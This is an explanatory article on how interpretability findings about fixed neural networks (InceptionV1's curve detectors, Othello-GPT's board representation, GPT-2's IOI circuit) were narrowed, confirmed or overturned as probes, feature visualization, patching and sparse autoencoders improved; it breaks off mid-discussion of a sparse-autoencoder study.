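# How interpretability claims about a fixed model change as tools improve

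## The three models and the tools used on them

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are numbers used in that arithmetic. Nobody designs the resulting procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the weights and the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes one input. Their findings matter in practice when people use them in an audit, an examination of a model that leads to conclusions about its safety.

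In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then looked for a record of the board in its activations. Their simplest detector, a linear probe, misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, and they concluded that any such record had no simple linear form. Within months, Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reported a linear record. Nanda also used linear probes on the same weights, but to detect whether a square held the current player's disc or the opponent's, rather than a black disc or a white one.

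### What frozen weights hold constant

A fixed model is a network whose weights are frozen and shared, so that different studies examine the same object. This makes it an experimental control, because when two studies of it disagree, the difference must come from something the researchers did. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) compare detailed work on one network to biologists' use of model organisms. A fixed model allows tighter control than a model organism such as the fruit fly, because every laboratory that downloads the weights has an identical copy, while individual flies differ.

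The control still leaves researchers several choices. They choose the inputs, which Wang and colleagues drew from 15 sentence templates, and the labels, such as black and white for discs. They also choose a baseline, and a score means little without one. The best linear probe that Li and colleagues trained got about 80% of squares right, but the same kind of probe gets about 72% right on a network with random weights.

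Standards of proof vary as well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that their field had not agreed on how to evaluate its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, while Olah and colleagues favoured falsifiable claims about small parts of a network. Two teams can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the measurements support a claim.

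### InceptionV1, Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, entered it in that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest as GoogLeNet and won the classification task. It has 22 layers and about 6.8 million weights, and it was trained on roughly 1.2 million labelled images. It is a convolutional network, which applies each of its small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Each detector is a neuron, a unit of a layer that has one activation value per input or position. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of people could hope to inspect each one, and a team at OpenAI set out to do so. Olah and colleagues drew most of their examples from this network.

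Othello-GPT has the much narrower job of predicting moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a sequence of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 playable squares, and trained a transformer to predict the next symbol. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream at each position in the sequence, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier positions to later ones.

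Othello-GPT has eight layers of eight heads and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The version that most researchers study learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. It ranks an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time. It appeals to researchers because a short program can work out the board from the moves, so anyone can score a claim about the network's record of the board square by square. Nanda recommended studying it because he considered it simple enough to make progress on and complicated enough to hold surprises. He also credits Li and colleagues' release of the weights, games and code with making his own project possible.

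GPT-2 small predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in English text. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld that model for fear of misuse and gave researchers GPT-2 small, a much smaller version, to experiment with. OpenAI first gave the smaller model's size as 117 million weights and later as 124 million, so both figures in the literature refer to the same model.

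GPT-2 writes badly by current standards. Researchers keep returning to it because it handles real language, runs on modest hardware, and has earlier findings they can check. Identical copies are also easy to get. The *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, listed about 10.1 million downloads in one month of 2026. OpenAI never released the training text, so nobody can trace a behaviour of the model back to the exact pages it learned from.

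### The tools

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or an occupied square. Researchers can investigate which feature activates a neuron in an image network by generating an image that activates it strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the method, which starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. Without further constraints the result is mostly high-frequency noise, so researchers penalise fine detail, or jitter and rotate the image between steps. The final image depends partly on those constraints.

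One such image, for a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. The photographs that activated the neuron were consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

Some neurons have no single description. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they called such neurons polysemantic. They suspected that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which they called superposition. They had seen a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car signal was spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Superposition is geometrically possible because a space of *n* dimensions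 has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

Probes work in the other direction, from the activations to a property that the researcher has picked in advance. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict that property from a network's activations. For one Othello square, a linear probe multiplies the activation vector *x* by a matrix *W* and turns the three resulting scores into probabilities for black, white and empty:

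p = softmax(*W* *x*)

A nonlinear probe adds a layer of computation between the activations and the prediction. Li and colleagues used one to reduce the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same probe on a network with random weights. But Nanda notes that, in an extreme case, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. Even when the probe doesn't do this, its accuracy shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

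To test whether a model uses a component, researchers interfere with its computation. In ablation, they replace the component's output and check how the model's behavior changes. The standard example, from Wang and colleagues, is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A researcher can set one attention head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they substituted the head's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. That average keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name belongs in this spot, but discards information about which name it should be. An average over ordinary IOI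 sentences would have kept some useful information, so the result depends on the choice of reference sentences.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If pasting a head's activation from a three-name sentence into the Mary and John run destroys the preference for "Mary", that head carried information the answer depended on. Wang and colleagues also devised path patching, which passes the pasted value only along chosen routes. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

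Experiments of this kind can add up to a circuit, a subset of components and connections that, on the researchers' account, carries out a behaviour. The word has shifted in meaning. For Olah and colleagues the parts of a circuit are features, joined by weights. Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads, a coarser unit, and their IOI circuit contains 26 of them. They judged it first by faithfulness: how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's outputs when they ablate the rest. Their measure *F* is the average gap between the model's raw score for "Mary" and its raw score for "John". The full model *M* has *F*(*M*) = 3.56, and the circuit *C* falls short by

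|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46

which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. They ablated only attention heads and left the other half of each layer running. The 87% therefore does not describe what 26 heads could do alone.

If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to answer, a researcher who finds one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria, completeness and minimality. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to make a difference. Their circuit failed the hardest completeness tests.

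The newest of the five tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In an invented example, it might replace hundreds of numbers at the word "Mary" with three entries, for a first name, a person already mentioned, and the start of a story. Researchers then try to label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. If superposition is real, such a list could separate the features that neurons mix together. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had hoped for a way of "unfolding" polysemantic neurons into pure features.

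### Five outcomes and five causes

Later work can affect a claim in five ways. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern the claim that a certain neuron detects curves.

| Outcome | Meaning | What later work finds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | The claim is false of the fixed model | The neuron responds to fur, and the first test photographs happened to show curved fur |
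| Narrowed | The claim is true of fewer cases | The neuron responds to curves only where the two sides differ in colour |
| Refined | The claim is true, and more detail is now available | The neuron adds up signals from short-line detectors along the arc |
| Confirmed | The claim survives a test that could have refuted it | The neuron stays quiet for straight lines and sharp corners |
| Undetermined | Several accounts fit equally well | "Curve detector" and "object-edge detector" predict the same activations on all the test images |

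Whether a claim has been narrowed or overturned is a matter of judgement, since a claim can be narrowed until little of it is left. Each verdict applies to a single claim, and one paper usually makes several. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) could write in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that they did not contradict Li and colleagues, because the finding that Othello-GPT keeps and uses a record of the board still held.

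Revisions also differ in what prompts them, and again five cases cover most of them. A new unit of analysis changes what is being described, for instance from single neurons to directions that combine many neurons. With new labels, the activations and the probe stay the same and only the categories change, as when "black" becomes "mine". A new baseline shows how much of a score would appear even if the claim were false, as the random-weight network did for the Othello probes. A new intervention alters the activations in a different way, such as by replacing them with an average instead of zero. New inputs test the claim on sentences or images other than those that first supported it. A paper often introduces two or more of these changes at once, which can make it hard to tell which one led to the revision.

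### Same weights or a retrained copy

This reasoning assumes that the later study examined the same weights, but some follow-up studies train a similar network of their own. Networks with different weights can share a name. Szegedy and colleagues trained seven versions of their network for the 2014 contest. Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on random games and another on about 112,000 games by human players. The model trained on human games ranks an illegal move first 5.17% of the time, about 500 times as often as the other.

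Nanda and colleagues state that they used the weights Li and colleagues released for the random-game version, so their result bears directly on the earlier claim. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), by contrast, covers Othello models of different depths, and a model with more or fewer than eight layers cannot have the same weights as the eight-layer original.

A study of a retrained copy can show whether a pattern is common among networks of that type. It can correct a claim about the original only if we assume that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues called this assumption universality, and suspected it was true, but described their evidence as anecdotal.

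## InceptionV1, 2017–2021: single neurons as the unit of explanation

The first detailed account of InceptionV1 described it one neuron at a time. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about convolutional neural networks, set out the plan, which was first to understand every neuron correctly and then to understand the weights that connect them. The second step depends on the first because a strong weight between a "line detector" and a "curve detector" explains something only if both labels are right.

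### Optimising an image for one neuron

The team found most of its labels with the help of feature visualization. A neuron in InceptionV1 has an activation at every position in the image, so the researcher first decides whether to raise it at one position or at all of them together. The images in *Feature Visualization* mostly do the latter. Write *a*(*x*) for the chosen quantity, where *x* is the list of pixel values, and ∇*a*(*x*) for its gradient, the effect on *a* of a tiny increase in each pixel. Each adjustment of the image is then a small step of size η:

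*x* ← *x* + η ∇*a*(*x*)

The published recipe repeats a refined version of this step 2,560 times, with two safeguards against high-frequency noise.

One safeguard is to disturb the image before every step. The program shifts it by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Noise that excites the neuron only when it lines up with particular pixels loses its effect, while a curve or an eye survives. The other safeguard makes the program adjust the strengths of coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, scaled so that fine detail builds up more slowly. The researchers could not tell whether this second change only speeds up the search or also alters which image it finds.

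Searching a collection for the photographs that most activate a neuron is easier than optimising an image, but photographs contain many things at once. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate. Olah's example is a neuron that responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect dog heads, only snouts, or a kind of fur found on heads. The optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which favoured the dog-head explanation.

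An image optimized to activate a neuron is evidence about extreme activations, and the neuron might respond weakly to something else entirely. Some researchers constrain the image more strongly, using a second network trained on real photographs to keep it natural, but then it is unclear which network a given detail came from. *Feature Visualization* concluded that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself, and researchers later tested whether the images mislead people.

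### The three claims of "Zoom In"

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues turned this way of working into three general claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

They added that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They called all three claims speculative and modelled them on the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They thought a strong statement that might be false was more useful than a vague one.

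In the first claim, a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest case puts all the weight on one neuron, but the claim does not require every feature to have its own neuron. In practice, the team described single neurons wherever it could, and it had some evidence for doing so. The 2017 work had found that random combinations of neurons often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did. It had also found no good way to choose among the combinations.

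Other researchers doubted that neurons had such meanings. Some had argued that image networks respond mainly to texture, or to patterns people cannot see, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah and colleagues answered with three examples. Curve detectors were the most thoroughly studied. High-low frequency detectors, which nobody on the team had expected to find, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The third example was a neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either way.

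### Ten curve detectors

Curves made a good test case because they are more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed that networks detect, but simpler than dog heads, which sceptics doubted that they detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate the neurons that detect them from the pixels. The team concentrated on ten of the 480 neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and its response is somewhat stronger if the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

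Images optimised to activate these neurons reliably contained curves. The images still contained curves when the researchers generated several for one neuron and rewarded differences between them, the method most likely to reveal a second, unrelated trigger.

The results were less clear on photographs. For one of the ten neurons, unit 379, a member of the team labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated", and "opposing curve", which meant a curve turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. Patches with strong activations were reliably curves. But the neuron is active on only about 11% of patches, usually weakly, and strong activations are so rare that most curves in the data set seemed to produce weak activation or none. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors.

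The researchers then weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, to estimate how much of the neuron's total output each kind of patch accounts for. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to mislabelled patches and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. To support this, they traced which parts of the patches had raised the activation, and found faint curves that the labeller had missed. This is reasonable but not an independent check, because the tracing uses the network's own weights and displays the result through feature visualization. Someone who doubted the label "curve detector" could therefore doubt the faint curves too.

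Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, since the researcher knows what is in the picture. Some simple drawings raised a curve neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the photographs. The response persisted across a wide range of radii, brightnesses and colours. Sharp corners activated the neuron less, and its activation grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges in the right orientation also activated it somewhat, which fits the label if a straight line counts as a curve of infinite radius.

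The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations. So although "curve detector" describes well what excites the neuron, it is a poor guide to the neuron's exact activation on a particular image.

To test the ten neurons as a family, the team rotated images that excited one of them. As an image turned, that neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape, and the next neuron became active as it faded. The researchers wrote that curve neurons "collectively span all orientations", but their circular plot of the ten neurons' responses to drawn curves has two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side. They explained the gaps partly by other neurons in the layer, "double curve" detectors, which respond to two different orientations and help fill the gaps, so the ten neurons don't cover every orientation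 on their own. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors in the gaps.

The team also traced where the curve neurons' output goes. Neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from curve neurons with the expected orientations and positions. Neurons in the next layer, mixed4a, are harder to label. One seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers relabelled it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that choosing between a shape and an object as the label was a judgement call.

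### How weights build a curve detector

If the label is right, the weights feeding a curve detector should look like instructions for detecting a curve. A neuron *j* at image position *p* computes roughly

*aⱼ*(*p*) = max(0, *bⱼ* + Σᵢ Σ_d *wᵢⱼ*(*d*) · *aᵢ*(*p* + *d*))

Here *i* runs over the neurons of the previous layer, *d* runs over the cells of a 5×5 window around *p*, and *bⱼ* is a constant. Activity of neuron *i* in cell *d* excites neuron *j* if the weight *wᵢⱼ*(*d*) is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

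To see how this can detect a shape, suppose three cells along an arc have a weight of +2 and all the others have −1. Short lines in all three arc cells give a total of 6. A straight line through one arc cell and two other cells gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the neuron stays inactive.

The real circuit builds curve detectors over several layers. Neurons near the input respond to short edges at particular angles, and the next layers combine these into line detectors and small curve detectors. The line detectors also use colour. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from neurons that respond to a change of colour across the line, and negative weights from those that respond to a change along it. The full curve detectors in mixed3b take input mainly from line detectors and from earlier, cruder curve detectors in mixed3a.

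An early curve detector connects to a full curve detector of the same orientation through a 5×5 grid of weights, and the positive weights in that grid form a curve. At each point along the curve, the full detector responds to an earlier neuron whose preferred shape is tangent to the curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points.

The pattern repeats for every orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described this as a symmetry of the weights. If *T* turns each detector into the one for a rotated version of its shape, then approximately

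*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

A researcher who understands how one curve detector is wired mostly understands the others. But the researchers illustrated this with four detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart, that they picked for their clean weights, and they warned that an individual neuron might be wired slightly differently. The published diagrams also simplify the network by multiplying two successive sets of weights into one and ignoring the step between them that sets negative values to zero. Many smaller weights into the curve detectors remained unexplained.

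The most demanding test was to build the circuit by hand. Olah's talk describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers, based on the team's understanding of the algorithm rather than InceptionV1's own weights. The new network had roughly 50,000 weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade version worked less well with varied colours and textures.

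This is unusually strong evidence, because a vague explanation would not have been enough to choose thousands of working weights. It shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The unexplained weights in InceptionV1 may also contribute, and the handmade network's trouble with colour and texture suggests that some of them do.

Editing InceptionV1 itself addresses that question more directly, and Olah reported such an edit to a higher-level circuit. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before a later neuron combines them. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Someone with a wrong account of the detector could have expected no change, or a change for animals facing either way.

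### Other networks and the third claim

The evidence for recurrence across models was weaker. The team had found curve detectors in every substantial vision model it had examined carefully, including AlexNet, an older image classifier, and some residual networks, a later design. Similar low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places rather than objects. But the claim was also that neurons are connected in similar ways across models. Olah and colleagues wrote that a proper test would characterise the same features in several layers of several models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. They had not yet done this. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since described a similar line-to-curve circuit in an image transformer.

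Olah and colleagues made one successful prediction. They trained a new network in which half the neurons had to exist in 16 rotated copies, and looked in its version of mixed3b for the families they knew from InceptionV1. They found detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. They valued the result because researchers doing qualitative work "should always be worried" about fooling themselves. The result shows that such features can form under different constraints, but because the new network classified images very badly, it provides little evidence about whether a good classifier needs them.

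### Branch specialization

The team also proposed, in *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), that related features gather in the same branch of the network. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into four branches, which process the same input in parallel and cannot use each other's results until they rejoin. The team suspected that the grouping came from a feedback loop in training, in which the first part of a branch develops features useful to the second part, which comes to rely on them.

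Their clearest case was again mixed3b. Its 5×5 branch, named for the size of its window, contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, or one in five. All 30 of the curve-related features the team had identified were in it, including circles, spirals and double curves. If each feature had landed in a branch at random, the probability of this would be about

(96/480)³⁰ = 0.2³⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

In the previous layer, all nine detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. Voss and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10⁸.

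These numbers rule out random placement but do not identify the cause. The 5×5 branch also has the largest window, which could suit large curves regardless of any specialisation. Voss and colleagues raised this objection and replied that if window size explained everything, the 5×5 branch of the previous layer should also contain curves, but it specialises in colour. They did not address the fact that the count covers only features the team had matched to single neurons. It would miss a feature spread over neurons in several branches, and Gorton later found many such features.

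Whenever the researchers retrained AlexNet, its first layer again split between black-and-white edges and colours. They had also seen branches in other models that seemed to specialise in curves, but had carefully characterised only the one in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer.

### Neurons without a single description

The best-known exception to the one-neuron approach was already in print in 2017. *Feature Visualization* showed that unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In 2020, *Zoom In* presented the same unit as a cat-and-car neuron, dropping foxes from the description and adding cat legs, although the weights had not changed. *Zoom In* ruled out a subtle property common to cats and cars, because the optimised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

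Such polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem for the second step of the plan than for the first. A researcher can list five meanings for one neuron and five for another, but the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues favoured superposition as the explanation, in which the network would need fewer neurons because features share them. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, one neuron can respond to both, and a later layer can tell from the other active neurons which is present. Superposition also implies that some features have no neuron of their own to inspect. In his talk, Olah listed as an open question whether researchers never notice some features because each is always a small part of many neurons.

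The team estimated how much of the network it understood, though it had no count of polysemantic neurons. Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", and he put coverage of early vision, the first five layers, at about 80%. If both figures use the same standard, the team understood roughly 850 of the 1,056 neurons in those layers but only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network, where the features closest to the final classification are.

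The depth of study varied just as much. The researchers had expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. They spent only a few minutes on some other neurons, and described many of their categories as matters of convenience. The evidence for the curve detectors therefore doesn't support the other labels, even though they appeared in the same catalogue. Distill, the online journal that published the series, told readers to treat it as early-stage exploratory research.

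The wording of the individual claims was not always so cautious:

| Claim | How the researchers put it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, or sometimes other directions, are understandable | "the typical case" | Olah and colleagues |
| The curve detectors detect curves | evidence "quite strong"; rare other triggers remain possible | Olah and colleagues |
| The curve family is complete | "jointly span the full range of orientations" | Olah and colleagues |
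| Weights between features are readable | "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights" | Olah and colleagues |
| Features and circuits recur across models | "likely true", on anecdotal evidence | Olah and colleagues |
| Features gather in branches | "exceptionally unlikely to have occurred by chance" | Voss and colleagues |

The first claim allows for combinations of neurons, so finding that most features are spread over many neurons would undermine the team's working method without refuting the claim. The claim that the curve family is complete is much easier to refute, since one orientation without a detector would be enough.

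## InceptionV1, 2021–2026: tests of the images and a search beyond neurons

Except for a few well-studied families such as the curve detectors, the labels in the InceptionV1 catalogue were based mostly on each neuron's optimised images and the photographs that activated it most. If those pictures explain a neuron, people who study them should be able to predict how it responds to a new image. From 2020, researchers centred on the University of Tübingen tested whether people could do this.

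### Predicting activations from pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs, one that activated a given neuron of InceptionV1 strongly and one that activated it weakly, and asked them to pick the strong one. To guide their choice, participants saw nine reference images that activated the neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either optimised images, made with the 2017 method, or other photographs. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

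The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 ± 4% of the time with optimised images and 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the optimised images did help, but less than the photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs.

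People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, so lack of training does not explain the result. An unlucky choice of neurons does not explain it either, because photographs were more helpful both for random neurons and for neurons hand-picked as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference was not significant.

A test on photographs may favour photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues replied that the test should use natural images because people want to know how a network treats them. That is a fair answer if the aim is prediction, but the 2017 argument for optimised images was that they isolate what causes a neuron to activate.

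Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument on the same network. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of each with a 90×90-pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. Someone who has learned that a dog's eyes activate a neuron should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

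The experiment involved 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. As references, each online participant saw optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the important patch, or nothing. People were right 60% of the time without references, 67% with optimised images, and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds. Two simple rules that need no references scored 63%; one was to choose the copy in which the main object is still visible. The optimised images therefore gave people some causal information, but little more than common sense would and no more than photographs did.

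The test was coarse because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what a neuron responds to. People did well on one neuron that seems to respond to yellow and black, and worse than chance on another. The researchers chose neurons from only two of the four branches, the 3×3 and pooling branches, so they did not test the ten curve detectors, which are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the newer networks it tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. A larger network might have been easier, because a network with more neurons has less need to make features share them. The study ran Borowski's choice task on 767 neurons in nine networks. The largest had about 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1, and some had been trained on 400 million images. The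 study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network.

Those scores come from the easiest version of the task, which uses the photographs at the two extremes of a neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell almost to chance with optimised images. They ran this harder version only on two forms of a later network, ResNet-50, but InceptionV1 might show a similar drop. This matters because even a curve detector, when active, is usually only weakly active.

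### Images that have nothing to do with the neuron

These experiments leave open whether an optimised image can completely misrepresent what a neuron responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that it can, by building a network where this happens.

They altered InceptionV1 by adding what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose neuron *F* responds to feathers and neuron *D* to doughnuts. A small added classifier *E* outputs 1 when the network is looking at a photograph and 0 when it is looking at an image from the optimisation process. Apart from details, the new neuron *A* then computes

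*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* = 1, the first term vanishes and *A* equals *F*. During optimisation, *E* = 0 and *A* equals *D*. The neuron responds to feathers in every photograph, but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

The researchers attached such a circuit to every neuron in the last layer, so that each neuron's optimised image was replaced by that of a different neuron. The altered network still classified 68.7% of test photographs correctly, compared with 69.1% before. In another version, the optimised images showed the Mona Lisa. A different method, applied to ResNet-50, made all 512 neurons in one layer produce nearly identical images without changing the network's accuracy.

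Nobody had put a trap like this into the copy of InceptionV1 that the Distill researchers studied. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined the unmodified network, to see whether it processes optimised images and photographs in the same way. They made an optimised image for each category in the last layer, where a neuron's meaning is known because training assigned it. If the image for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do. For each layer they measured three average correlations between patterns of activation, and combined them into a score:

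*s* = (*r*_optimised − *r*_different) / (*r*_same − *r*_different)

Here *r*_optimised compares photographs of a category with its optimised image, *r*_same compares photographs within one category, and *r*_different compares photographs from different categories. For the category "cat", a score of 1 means that the optimised image is as similar to cat photographs in that layer as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph from another category, such as pizza, would be.

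The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence for this is good for last-layer images made with this method. It doesn't transfer easily to a curve detector, because only four layers separate the detector from the pixels and its optimised image contains little except a curve. The correlations also include every neuron in a layer, even those with no influence on the category in question.

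In the third part of the work, Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone can predict a neuron's activations from its extremes alone. Someone who knows only which inputs give the lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are, can guess the midpoint for any other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. No method can guarantee a smaller error if the neuron could belong to an arbitrary neural network, because some network with the same two extreme images has an input for which the guess is wrong by at least half the range. The extreme images alone do not even guarantee a correct answer about whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

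The proof applies to someone who has the images and no other knowledge of the network. The Distill researchers also had the weights. An outside auditor may be closer to the situation in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on these images to audit a model someone else trained. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### How much the curve evidence depended on the images

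Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) anticipated part of this problem in *Curve Detectors*, where they wrote that there was "no substitute" for looking at how a neuron responds to real images. They defended the label on the grounds that many methods agreed, and argued that researchers are unlikely to have missed something big if every method supports the same conclusion.

The strength of this defence depends on how independent the methods are. Olah and colleagues had listed seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Optimised images supply just one of these, but they also affect some of the others indirectly. Reading the weights, for instance, relies on labels for the neurons in the previous layer, and many of those labels came partly from optimised images. The tests with drawn curves avoid this dependence. The handmade network in *Curve Circuits* mostly avoids it too, since its responses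 to drawn curves can be compared directly with InceptionV1's.

So the case for the curve detectors holds without the optimised images, but we can't say the same of the thousands of neurons that researchers examined more briefly. Cammarata and colleagues thought that optimised images and photographs, which anyone could look up in seconds, were together strong evidence of what a neuron does. The Tübingen experiments suggest that the photographs provide more of that evidence than the optimised images do, and that the evidence is mostly about the neuron's strongest activations. A label based on a quick look is a reasonable hypothesis about those activations.

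### Replacing neurons with directions

All of these tests treated the individual neuron as the unit to explain. If the network spreads a feature over many neurons, better pictures of each neuron will not reveal it. Gorton therefore looked for features across neurons by training sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers that the 2020 catalogue had covered.

An autoencoder of this kind approximates the activations *x* at one position in an image as

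*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

where *fᵢ*(*x*) is the amount of direction *dᵢ* present, and the constant *b* is the same for every image. Training balances two aims, a small error and little total activity:

error = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) ‖*dᵢ*‖

Here *x̂* is the approximation. A larger λ makes activity more expensive, so the autoencoder has to describe each position with less of it.

Gorton's lists had twice as many directions as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. To save computation, she covered only one branch in each of these last two layers. In mixed3b she chose the 5×5 branch, whose 96 neurons gave her 768 directions. She sampled ten positions from each training image, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and have small activations. She trained the autoencoder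 until it had processed five billion sets of activations.

She also had to fix Lucent, a library many people use to run InceptionV1. It handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original code, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. Researchers using the same weights are studying the same model only if their code also does the same calculations.

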